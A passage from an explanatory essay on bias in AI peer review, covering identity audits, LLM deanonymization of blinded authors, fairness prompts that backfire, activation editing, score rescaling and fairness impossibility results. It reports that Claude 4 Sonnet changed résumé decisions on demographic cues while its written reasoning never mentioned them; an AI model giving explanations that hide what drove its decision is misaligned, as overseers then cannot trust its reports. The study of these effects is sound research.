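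None of this tests for identity bias. RapidPeer removes authors' names before review, and Claude received the same anonymous manuscripts. Claude may have found some authors through its web searches, but each manuscript had only one set of authors, so its reviews couldn't be compared with reviews of the same work under other names. The reviewers also didn't have to say whether a paper deserved publication, the judgment in which the identity audits found their effects. King and Worthington don't claim to have tested for identity bias, and they list bias towards prestigious institutions and famous authors among the known worries about AI reviewers.

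The researchers could easily test Claude for identity bias by having it review the same 124 manuscripts again, with a famous or an unknown university on the title page, and counting the weaknesses it lists each time. Testing human reviewers this way would be harder, since each manuscript would need new reviewers.

### Replies to the Harvard study

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several criticisms that appeared within days. One is that nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, so the result may not apply to other kinds of research. King and Worthington say the collection included purely qualitative studies, but there could have been very few.

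Another criticism is that a language model came up with the seven areas on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and nobody checked them against areas that people had chosen. This affects the results for those areas, but not the count of incorrect claims or the main result, which is an overall comparison that GPT-5.5 made from the two reviews alone.

Critics also suspected that the editors were not experts in the manuscripts' fields. This matters more because the editors were the only human judges and relied only on the reviews. Despite these objections, Erz accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them on drafts before showing them to colleagues. The disagreement is mainly about whether this means journals no longer need human reviewers.

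Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, is more sympathetic but similarly distinguishes between helping authors improve their papers and helping editors decide which papers to publish. The Harvard study tested only the first. Turner thinks an accountable person should still decide whether a paper is important enough for a journal. The distinction also matters for bias, because a biased decision does far more damage than biased suggestions, which an author can ignore.

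King and Worthington helped create and run rapidPeer, a conflict of interest they disclosed. They point out that the study hardly promotes the service, since its experts did worse than the AI.

### Comparisons that point in other directions

King and Worthington cite two other studies from 2026, which had differing results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did about 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were written by AI. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

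These findings may be compatible, because AI reviews can be less varied than human ones and still impress an editor who reads them one at a time. The studies also used different models and different human reviewers. Variety and editors' opinions are both measures of review quality, so resolving the disagreement would not show whether the models treat authors equally.

The most detailed human judgements come from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University. Forty-five scientists from the papers' own subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

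On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human reviewer. This scoring favours reviewers who make only their best points. The AI reviewers could raise at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8, so a person could score lower and still give more useful advice in total. In a comparison of whole reviews, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, according to CMU's project page.

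The Carnegie Mellon scientists also found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, which seems to contradict the Harvard result. This may be partly because Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model and because the Harvard study counted errors by all the human reviewers, not just the best ones. The Harvard study also counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, whereas a specialist can also reject a criticism because it misunderstands how people in the field work. Kim, Yoon and colleagues list poor knowledge of a subfield's methods as one of the three main causes of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms, and the Harvard check would have missed many errors of that kind.

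Two AI reviewers of the same paper also overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. But about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had not been raised by any human reviewer. One AI review could therefore add a good deal to a set of human reviews, while a second or third would add less.

The weakness in specialised subfields comes closest to evidence of bias among the findings in these comparisons. A model's training data probably covers popular methods far more than those of a small field. If the model wrongly criticises papers from small fields more often, their authors are at a disadvantage even when names are hidden. Averaging several models would help little if they all lack the same knowledge. Researchers could first test for this by using the Carnegie Mellon ratings to compare the share of incorrect criticisms in large and small subfields.

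## What can be removed: hiding identities, instructing models, changing models and correcting scores

If an AI reviewer favours famous universities, an editor can remove the author's name from the paper, tell the model to ignore the name, change the model, or adjust the scores afterwards. These remedies fail in different ways, and correcting the reviewer's leniency can make its favouritism matter more.

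### Hiding the author

A model receives only the text it is given, so deleting the author line removes the direct cue to identity. The operator can also keep a copy of that text to check later, whereas there is no similar way to check whether a human reviewer has seen the preprint. Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding partly for this reason. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the economics audit, also advises editors to withhold names, affiliations and other identifying details. The identity audits produced their effects by adding an author line, so leaving it out should remove most of those effects.

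A model may recognise a paper even when the names are removed. When Howell and colleagues prepared ten *PNAS* papers for their experiment, GPT-4o Mini could tell who had written six of the ten without seeing the names. It had no internet access, and the papers were published after its training data ended, but preprints and press coverage had circulated earlier and entered the training data. The team altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name anyone. That works for an experiment, but a journal that reworded every abstract would have the model judge a slightly different paper from the one submitted.

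In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested whether a model can work out who wrote a paper that wasn't in its training data. They gave two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024 and 2025. Both models' training data ended in 2023, and the team discarded papers if it found earlier preprints of them. For each paper, the model ranked five candidates, usually the real last author and four researchers who worked on similar topics.

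Random guessing would put the right person first 20% of the time, while Qwen did so 42% of the time and Llama 40%. Qwen's figure rose to 69% when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields. An abstract's topic therefore reveals a lot about the person's identity, and the way the abstract frames a problem seems to reveal a little more.

Twenty graduate researchers tried the same task on five machine-learning papers each and were right 11% of the time. That is well below chance, and they ranked the real author last in 39% of cases, so something in the task must have misled them, or the scoring handled tied answers badly. Chance is therefore a better baseline for the models than the researchers' score. The models did about twice as well as chance, though Gloire and Mitra report a nearly fourfold improvement because they compare the models with the researchers.

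The models also chose from a list of names, and in preliminary trials without one they often named people outside the dataset or gave incomplete answers. Recognition is probably a bigger problem when a model has already been exposed to the work, as GPT-4o Mini had. Well-known authors attract more press coverage, so blinding may fail most often for the people whose names would help them most. Gloire and Mitra didn't test whether recognising an author changes a review. They worry mainly about human reviewers, who could now ask a model in seconds which of a few candidates wrote a paper.

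Rewriting can partly disguise an author's style. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a model explain how it had identified the author of a news article, then used the explanation to guide a rewrite. This made authors harder to identify while keeping the meaning. It would help less with research papers, because any rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps the topic and framing. A rewrite can also introduce invented results, as one did in Baumann and colleagues' experiment.

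### Cues that blinding leaves in place

A reviewer who can't identify the author may still be able to guess what kind of author wrote the paper. A paper that reports training on a thousand of the latest chips probably comes from a large company. Spelling and phrasing can suggest a country or a first language, and some topics are studied mostly by a few rich laboratories. A conference can't simply delete these details, since reviewers need to know the computing budget to judge the experiments.

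In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that models can still favour one group of candidates when résumés are anonymised. They added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Several models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, although no résumé stated the candidate's race. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so race might not be the whole explanation.

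*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* provides the nearest evidence for peer review. Four models scored 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers using text extracted from the PDFs, and the researchers added author information only after the models had scored them. The models gave higher scores than human reviewers did, but the gap was 0.07 to 0.09 points smaller for papers with a high share of authors at top universities and companies than for comparable papers with a low share. So there is no sign that indirect cues led the models to favour top institutions more than human reviewers did.

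This is weak reassurance, though. A model that gives nearly every paper the same generous score will exceed human scores by less when those scores are high, as they tend to be for papers from top institutions. The researchers adjusted for a prediction of each paper's human score, but the prediction explained only 37% of the variation. A cleaner test would give a model two versions of a paper that differ only in the computing budget. Even then, a higher score for the larger budget might be fair if the larger experiment provided stronger evidence.

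### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore who the author is. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested how well such instructions work against racial and gender bias. They wrote 65 scenarios in which someone decides whether to give a person a loan, a promotion or something similar. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither race nor gender.

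For each version, they recorded the log-odds of a "yes", where 0 means a 50% chance. They then compared each result with the same model's log-odds for the blinded version. The table shows the average distance between the two, which a perfect instruction would reduce to 0.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
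| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted copy, shown later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

These distances are large. A shift of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%. Every instruction made the results worse by this measure, and asking the models to imagine not knowing had the worst effect.

The instructions did narrow some of the average gaps between groups. This is consistent with the table because an instruction can shift the answers for everyone in the same direction. For example, both models became more likely to answer "yes" when told to ignore race and gender. An AI reviewer given such an instruction might treat two universities more equally but also become more lenient towards both.

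Some biases also reversed. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 on the log-odds scale. When Christian and Mazor asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

Letting a model put the question to a fresh copy of itself with the details removed did work, because the copy can't use information it doesn't have. But when told to ignore race and gender, the models used this option in only 24% to 30% of cases, and they often left a "he" or "she" in the text. Instead of instructing the model, an operator could properly redact the paper before sending it.

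### Why a fairness prompt can pass a test and then fail

Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed account of fair hiring, on models that screened résumés. The instructions worked in a simple test, where interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four open models.

The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, as a real employer would. With the same instructions, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates.

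Conference reviewing looks more like the second test, because the prompt may contain pages of reviewer guidelines, the name of the venue and an instruction to be selective. An instruction to be fair that works in a short trial could fail in a real conference prompt.

Reading the model's explanation would not reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

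### Editing the model

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information from inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers called an activation. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. For example, activations for text about women tend to lie further along a gender direction than activations for text about men. If a model's decision depends on position along this direction, moving all the activations to the same position should remove gender's effect on the decision.

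The edit has four steps, which the researchers carried out for race and gender in every layer:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from two groups and average the activations for each. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its usual spread: d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001). Scale d to a length of 1 to get the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
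4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace every activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the group averages are (4, 1) and (2, 1) and both numbers have the same spread, then u is (1, 0) and b is 3. Two equally experienced applicants from different groups might produce (4.2, 5) and (1.9, 5). The edit changes both to (3, 5), leaving the second number, which could represent experience, unchanged.

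Karvonen and Marks also tried setting the position to zero. This stopped the Gemma 3 models from giving valid answers, presumably because their positions are normally far from zero. Using the midpoint was much less disruptive.

In the realistic tests, the edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also reduced the bias caused by the colleges, even though the researchers found the directions using invented scenarios unrelated to those colleges. This is the most impressive part of the result, because deleting candidates' names would not have removed that cue.

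The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a similar experiment in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025). They also found that prompts are insufficient and can make bias worse. Editing how a small Gemma model represented race cut its bias by 37% to 57%, but a harmless-looking change to the prompt could change that representation, so an edit made for one prompt might not work with another. Karvonen and Marks's edit may have generalized better because they edited every position in every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited only the last position in the text.

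### Would the edit work for peer review?

There are good reasons to doubt that the hiring results would carry over to peer review. Karvonen and Marks treated race and gender as pairs of opposites, whereas prestige comes in many degrees and depends on the field. More importantly, a model may not represent prestige separately from quality. If it learned from text in which famous universities and strong research appear together, the direction from Bridgewater State to Harvard may also run from weak research to strong. Moving every paper to the midpoint could then remove some of the model's ability to judge papers. MMLU wouldn't reveal that damage, because answering exam questions is very different from reviewing.

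The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers. Outsiders have this access for open models, but only the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini have it for theirs. A conference using one of those models would have to rely on its developer to apply the method.

Researchers could still test this idea by finding a prestige direction from pairs of identical papers with different author lines, editing it out of an open model and repeating the identity audit. If the gap between universities closed and the model could still tell accepted papers from rejected ones, the edit would be useful for cues that nobody can delete from a paper, though for the author line deletion is simpler.

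### Gender, prestige and overcorrection

In the review audits, prestige mattered more consistently than gender. Howell and colleagues attribute this to post-training: developers work hard to stop their models discriminating by race or gender, but nobody seems to have trained them to treat authors from Harvard and Bridgewater State alike. This explanation is plausible, because anti-discrimination laws cover race and gender but not university affiliation, and many annotators would probably consider a degree from a good university fair to mention.

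A simpler explanation is that models learned the pattern from people. Human reviewers also seem to react much more to fame than to gender, so a model trained on human writing might do the same without any correction. We can't tell from the review audits which explanation is right.

Hiring tests provide better evidence that post-training matters. Whenever adding realistic detail produced a bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Résumé experiments with human employers found discrimination against Black applicants, so a model that simply imitated people would be expected to favour white candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity statements in Meta's description caused the bias, but deleting them left it at a similar size.

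Something similar occasionally happens in reviews. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a few cases in which a model guessed that a paper from a little-known university might be the author's first and gave it a slightly higher rating. This holds authors to different standards, even if many people would find it kinder than favoring MIT. Such preferences also make anti-bias instructions harder to get right. When Christian and Mazor told Qwen to ignore gender, its preference for women in their scenarios became slightly stronger.

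### Subtracting the leniency

If a model scores papers 2.4 points too high on average, subtracting 2.4 from every score seems to be an easy fix. Suppose a conference accepts papers that score at least 5.5. Papers F and G are equally good and paper H is weaker, but the model gives F an extra 0.2 points because it comes from a famous university.

| Paper | Model's score | After subtracting 2.4 | After rescaling |
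|---|---|---|---|
| F, famous university | 8.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| G, unknown university | 7.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| H, unknown university | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the order of the papers or the gap between F and G, but it can make that gap affect which papers get in. The model's scores were so generous that both papers got in before the correction, but only F gets in afterwards.

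The last column uses a formula from *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, which also corrects for rating compression by stretching the scores. Write A for the model's score, H for human scores, μ for an average and σ for the spread:

A′ = aA + b, where a = σ(H) / σ(A) and b = μ(H) − a × μ(A)

In the example, human scores average 5.4 and model scores 7.8, and human scores are three times as spread out. So a is 3, b is −18, and F's score becomes 3 × 8.0 − 18 = 6.0. The order stays the same, but the famous university's advantage grows from 0.2 points to 0.6. Stretching the scores makes real differences in quality easier to see, but it enlarges bias and noise by the same factor.

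Stretching models' scores to match the human range makes little sense when those scores are severely compressed. In Alharbi's text-only test, average human scores ranged from 3.4 for clearly rejected papers to 6.8 for clearly accepted ones, while both models' averages ranged only from 7.0 to 7.2. Matching the human range would require multiplying the differences between the models' scores by about 17. Qwen's 0.06-point gap between prestigious and obscure affiliations, which could easily be due to chance, would then become about one point.

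### Asking for lower scores

The same ICLR study tested whether a prompt could correct the bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated all 7,083 papers under ten prompts, four of which appear below. The rank correlation measures how closely the model's ranking of the papers matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Prompt | Average excess over human score | Average error per paper | Rank correlation |
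|---|---|---|---|
| Review form only | 1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| Standard review | 1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Be selective; if undecided, choose the lower score | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| Use past score patterns, then lower the score by a point or two | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |

Telling the model to be selective cut the average error by 40% compared with the review form alone, without harming the ranking. Telling it to lower the score brought the average almost exactly into line with human reviewers' scores, but produced the worst ranking of all ten prompts. The best ranking came from a prompt whose scores were 1.33 points too high on average, so a conference that chose its prompt by average score would have made a poor choice.

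Applying a single correction to all scores also leaves differences between fields. After the researchers rescaled the scores of four models to match the human average and spread, all four still scored papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points lower than the human reviewers did, and papers on AI ethics higher. A conference could correct each field separately, but this assumes that its human reviewers were fair to each field.

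Each model would also need its own correction, since Gemini was more generous than GPT and Claude in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's test. In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, DeepSeek's ratings clustered at 2 and 8, while the share of 8s was 33 percentage points higher for Qwen than for people. One remedy is to match the distributions, so that the paper the model rated highest receives the highest human score, the next paper receives the second highest, and so on. This corrects the distribution of scores but can't distinguish between papers that all got an 8.

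Of the models in *PRAIB*, OpenReviewer had the score distribution most like that of human reviewers. Its developers had trained it further on real reviews. Such training may correct how a model uses the scoring scale, but it can also teach the model whatever preferences the reviews contain.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that only the rank correlation with experts matters, because anyone can rescale inflated scores. This is right for leniency, but rank correlation is a poor guide to bias. If a panel favoured prestigious applicants, a model that reproduced its ranking would get a perfect correlation and favour the same people.

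### Panels of different models

Using models from other companies might cancel out one model's bias, but only if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority.

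With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, a panel is worth this many independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

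The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to the more accurate models didn't help much. These were short questions with a fixed set of answers, so the figures may not hold for reviews, but Wei and colleagues' panel of eight AI reviewers was also equivalent to only about three people.

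In the economics audit, a panel that averaged the four models' scores would still have favored prestige. A prominent man's name would have added about 0.26 points to the panel's score, much more than the 0.03 it added with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least biased model on this measure. Claude was the most biased on the gap between MIT and Chulalongkorn, which was 0.26 points for Claude and would have been about 0.20 for the panel.

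A panel could do better when its models' biases point in different directions. In the ICLR audit, some models favoured women and others favoured men, so those preferences would partly cancel out.

### Rules for using the reviews

Conferences can also limit what an AI review can do. AAAI-26 asked its system for comments without scores, so the system's leniency and rating compression did not enter the average scores. But a biased list of weaknesses can still lead readers to score a paper lower.

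Another common rule is that people make the decisions. CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, has set out this rule in unusual detail for its 2027 meeting. Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* that no AI system will accept or reject a paper. They add that a "human in the loop" is not enough unless everyone knows what the tool produces, who sees it and what happens when a person disagrees with it.

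Their post covers four tools. One checks that submissions are complete, another suggests matches between papers and reviewers, and a third helps identify papers to reject without review. The fourth would assess papers against a rubric to support such rejections, but the organisers are not using it for 2027. They promise to report on the tools after the conference.

Having people make the final decision only partly protects against bias in a screening tool. CHI 2027 says that its tool flags papers and senior committee members then check them. Suppose the tool flags 50 of 1,000 conventional papers and 100 of 1,000 equally suitable interpretive ones. If the committee treats all flagged papers alike and rejects half of them in each group, it will reject 25 conventional papers and 50 interpretive ones. Cox and colleagues ask whether the tools could disadvantage qualitative, interpretive or design-led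 work.

They also argue that the fair comparison is with existing human review, which misses things too. Automated checks have found citations of apparently non-existent publications in papers that had already passed human review at NeurIPS and ICLR. A cited publication either exists or doesn't, so checking for it leaves little room for favouritism, much less than deciding whether a paper suits the conference.

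The remaining safeguard is to test for bias regularly, as Howell and colleagues recommend. A conference could run an identity audit on a few hundred past submissions, including many borderline ones. It would need to use its full prompt and guidelines, because Karvonen and Marks found that bias can emerge only when realistic details are included, and to repeat the audit whenever the model or prompt changed.

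## Why some argue that bias cannot be removed entirely

Removing the author's name from a paper leaves other clues to who wrote it, and instructions to be fair can backfire. Some researchers argue that no remedy could completely free a language model, or any other reviewer, of bias. Their reasons concern how models learn, how people measure fairness and what makes a paper good.

### Facts and stereotypes learned the same way

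*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) starts from three things that are statistically true of nurses in the United States: they work in healthcare, they tend to wear blue at work, and they tend to wear a dress on formal occasions. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the other two just happen to be true. There is no harm in using the second, but it would be wrong to use the third to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

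To predict human text well, a language model has to learn the patterns behind it, which include people's prejudices as well as grammar and facts. All of these reach the model in the same form, as words that tend to appear together, and training rewards it for learning each of them. Resnik concludes that the model has no basis for telling the prejudices apart from the rest.

On Resnik's account, a model learns three kinds of pattern in the same way, and peer review has examples of each. By definition, a theorem needs a proof. Strong machine-learning papers usually compare their method with several others, and a reviewer may reasonably look for this. Strong papers may also come more often from famous universities, but a reviewer should ignore that.

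Text alone may be enough to separate definitions from tendencies. People often write about male nurses but rarely about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare, so definitions leave a different statistical trace from tendencies. People also write about what is unfair, and a model's training data may include journal policies that tell reviewers to disregard affiliation. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction but denies that this shows the model relies on it internally. He concedes that he has no proof that it doesn't.

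In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) examined how two small models process sentences in which gender is a matter of fact ("The sister is nice, isn't she") and sentences in which it is a stereotype ("The nurse is nice, isn't she"). The parts of the network that handled one kind could largely handle the other. Switching off the 50 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to stereotyped guesses lowered the average probability of the stereotyped answer from 67.7% to 47.0%, but it also lowered the probability of the correct answer in the factual sentences from 91.5% to 79.9%.

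This partly supports Resnik. Stereotypes fell by about 21 percentage points and facts by about 12, so the two overlap but are not identical. Switching neurons off is also a crude method, and Karvonen and Marks did much less damage by moving activations to a midpoint.

An editor may care less about what happens inside the model than about whether information it shouldn't use changes the score. Resnik defines harmful bias by comparing two sets of probabilities for the model's possible outputs, one based on everything the model represents about the input and the other leaving out whatever it would be wrong to use. (The printed formula takes the inverse of the difference between them, which appears to be a mistake, since it would rate a model as most biased when it ignored the information it shouldn't use.) An identity audit makes almost the same comparison without needing access to the model's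 internals.

### Could later training supply the distinction?

Resnik doubts that post-training can solve the problem, because it relies on annotators, whose own biases replace some of those in the training text. Norms also change, sometimes faster than companies release models. The usual method also penalises the model for moving too far from its original state, because a model trained only for annotators' approval can produce gibberish that scores well. Developers therefore have to balance removing prejudice against keeping useful knowledge.

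That trade-off may not be severe for peer review. The penalty limits how much a model changes overall, and a better university affected scores so little in the ICLR audit that a model would need to change only slightly to ignore it.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, which none of the identity audits had done. It measured social stereotypes in more than 780 model versions saved at different stages of training. In one small model, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pre-training, at about the time the model became competent at language. The bias then stayed fairly steady through post-training. Stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in one model family and 10% in another, and shrank by 9% in a third.

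The team also disrupted the words that named a group, which weakened the stereotype, then restored the model's internal activations one at a time. Activations copied from the model before post-training brought the stereotype back about as well as the post-trained model's own, so post-training had apparently left the underlying representation in place.

This is good evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't remove stereotypes, but it has limits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the activation experiments used models about a tenth of that size. Yahia and colleagues also compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences. Post-training is meant to change how a model responds to requests, so it could make a review fairer and still leave those probabilities unchanged.

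Training aimed specifically at bias has done better. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that its method lowered stereotype scores by 12 to 16 points in four models while preserving their language ability. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) gives an example close to Resnik's. After debiasing, the older model ALBERT was much less likely to choose different pronouns for a nurse and a doctor in the same sentence.

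Later training can teach a model to avoid associations that people have already judged unacceptable and can spell out, as in "ignore the author's university." It is much harder to do this for a prejudice that nobody has noticed, such as a dislike of the phrasing common in one country.

Training a model to ignore a characteristic everywhere can also cause mistakes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that treating groups differently is sometimes correct, for example when a question concerns the American military draft, which applies only to men. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias may make them worse at recognising such cases. A reviewer should ignore that an author works in Lagos, but may need to know that all participants in a study live there before judging whether the results apply elsewhere.

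Researchers could test whether a reviewing model can distinguish cases that call for equal treatment from cases that warrant different treatment. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses sets of 1,000 cases of each kind. A version for peer review could mention the same country as the author's address in some cases and as the source of the data in others.

### When measures of fairness conflict

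The next argument would apply even to a reviewer with no prejudices. It comes from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were true and that the second led to the first. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. When the rates differ like this, a label that is equally reliable for both groups must produce unequal errors.

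The same arithmetic applies to papers. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers from each of two groups of universities. Half of Group 1's papers are sound, compared with a quarter of Group 2's. The journal rejects 20% of the sound papers in each group, and 80% of the papers it accepts from each group are sound.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers | 500 | 250 |
| Unsound papers | 500 | 750 |
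| Sound papers accepted | 400 (80%) | 200 (80%) |
| Unsound papers accepted | 100 (20%) | 50 (6.7%) |
| Share of accepted papers that are sound | 80% | 80% |

The journal seems fair by two reasonable measures. Sound papers from both groups have the same chance of being accepted, and accepted papers from both groups are equally likely to be sound. But an unsound paper from Group 1 is three times as likely to be accepted as one from Group 2.

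Chouldechova's equation shows why. Write p for the share of papers that are sound, v for the share of accepted papers that are sound, and m for the share of sound papers that the journal misses:

share of unsound papers accepted = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for Group 1 and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 6.7%, for Group 2. The journal has made v and m the same for both groups, so the difference in p must produce a difference in the result.

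Any way of fixing this makes another measure unequal. The journal could accept 150 unsound papers from Group 2, which would also be 20% of that group's unsound papers, but then only 57% of its accepted papers from Group 2 would be sound, and readers would have good reason to distrust them. It could instead accept only 33 unsound papers from Group 1, but then 92% of its accepted papers from Group 1 would be sound, against 80% from Group 2. To lower the 92% to 80% without accepting more unsound papers, it would have to accept only 133 of Group 1's 500 sound papers.

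Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Applied to papers, their conditions require that a given score imply the same chance of being sound in both groups, that sound papers receive the same average score in both, and that unsound papers do too. A model that gave every paper a 6 would satisfy the last two conditions. It would fail the first, because a 6 would mean a 50% chance of being sound in Group 1 and 25% in Group 2.

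### When the conflict disappears

All three conditions can hold together only if both groups have the same share of sound papers or the reviewer judges perfectly. The second requirement is slightly weaker for accept-or-reject decisions. A journal that never accepted an unsound paper could reject 20% of the sound ones in each group and still meet all three conditions.

The conflict also shrinks as the groups become more alike. If 30% of one group's papers were sound and 27% of the other's, the journal in the example would accept 8.6% of the first group's unsound papers and 7.4% of the second's, a difference few people would notice. Nobody knows the real shares, since reviewers disagree about which papers are sound, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the conflict in peer review is serious or trivial.

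The conflict is arguably less serious in peer review than in court. Wrongly judging a defendant dangerous can keep a harmless person in jail, whereas nobody has a right to publish an unsound paper. An editor could reasonably try to treat both groups' sound papers equally and make their publications equally trustworthy, while accepting that their unsound papers would be treated differently. That difference would still do some harm, since Group 1's authors would get 100 undeserved publications and Group 2's only 50.

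The theorem also doesn't show that reviewer bias, as defined here, is unavoidable. A reviewer could apply the same criteria in the same way to all 2,000 papers and still make different kinds of error in the two groups, so a gap in error rates doesn't prove bias. Closing the gap might require a lower threshold for one group, which would be bias under this definition.

### One model for every purpose

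Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that no single standard of fairness suits a general-purpose model, because people use the same model to screen loan applicants, edit emails and answer medical questions. A lender shouldn't consider an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's. Removing that information to make the model fair in one setting could make it useless in another. Developers also can't strip every sensitive detail from the training text without distorting what it says.

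A model that reviews papers has a much narrower job than a general-purpose model. The venue publishes its criteria, and most of the characteristics that reviewers should ignore are easy to list. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing fairness in specific settings, and they acknowledge that their argument is not mathematical, so "impossibility" in their title is a weaker claim than it would be in a theorem. Their argument gives a conference good reason to distrust a developer's assurance that a model is fair in general, but testing the model as a reviewer is still worthwhile.

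Some also warn that a review process can be unfair even if each step is fair on its own. For example, if two groups each submit 1,000 papers, a model and an editor might each, screening alone, pass 500 from each group. If they would pass the same 500 papers from Group 1 but agree on only 250 from Group 2, then using both screens lets through twice as many papers from Group 1, and an audit of the model alone would miss this.

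### No neutral standard of merit

The last argument is that every judgement rests on assumptions that the evidence can't supply. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without any bias could not learn. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" besides fitting the examples.

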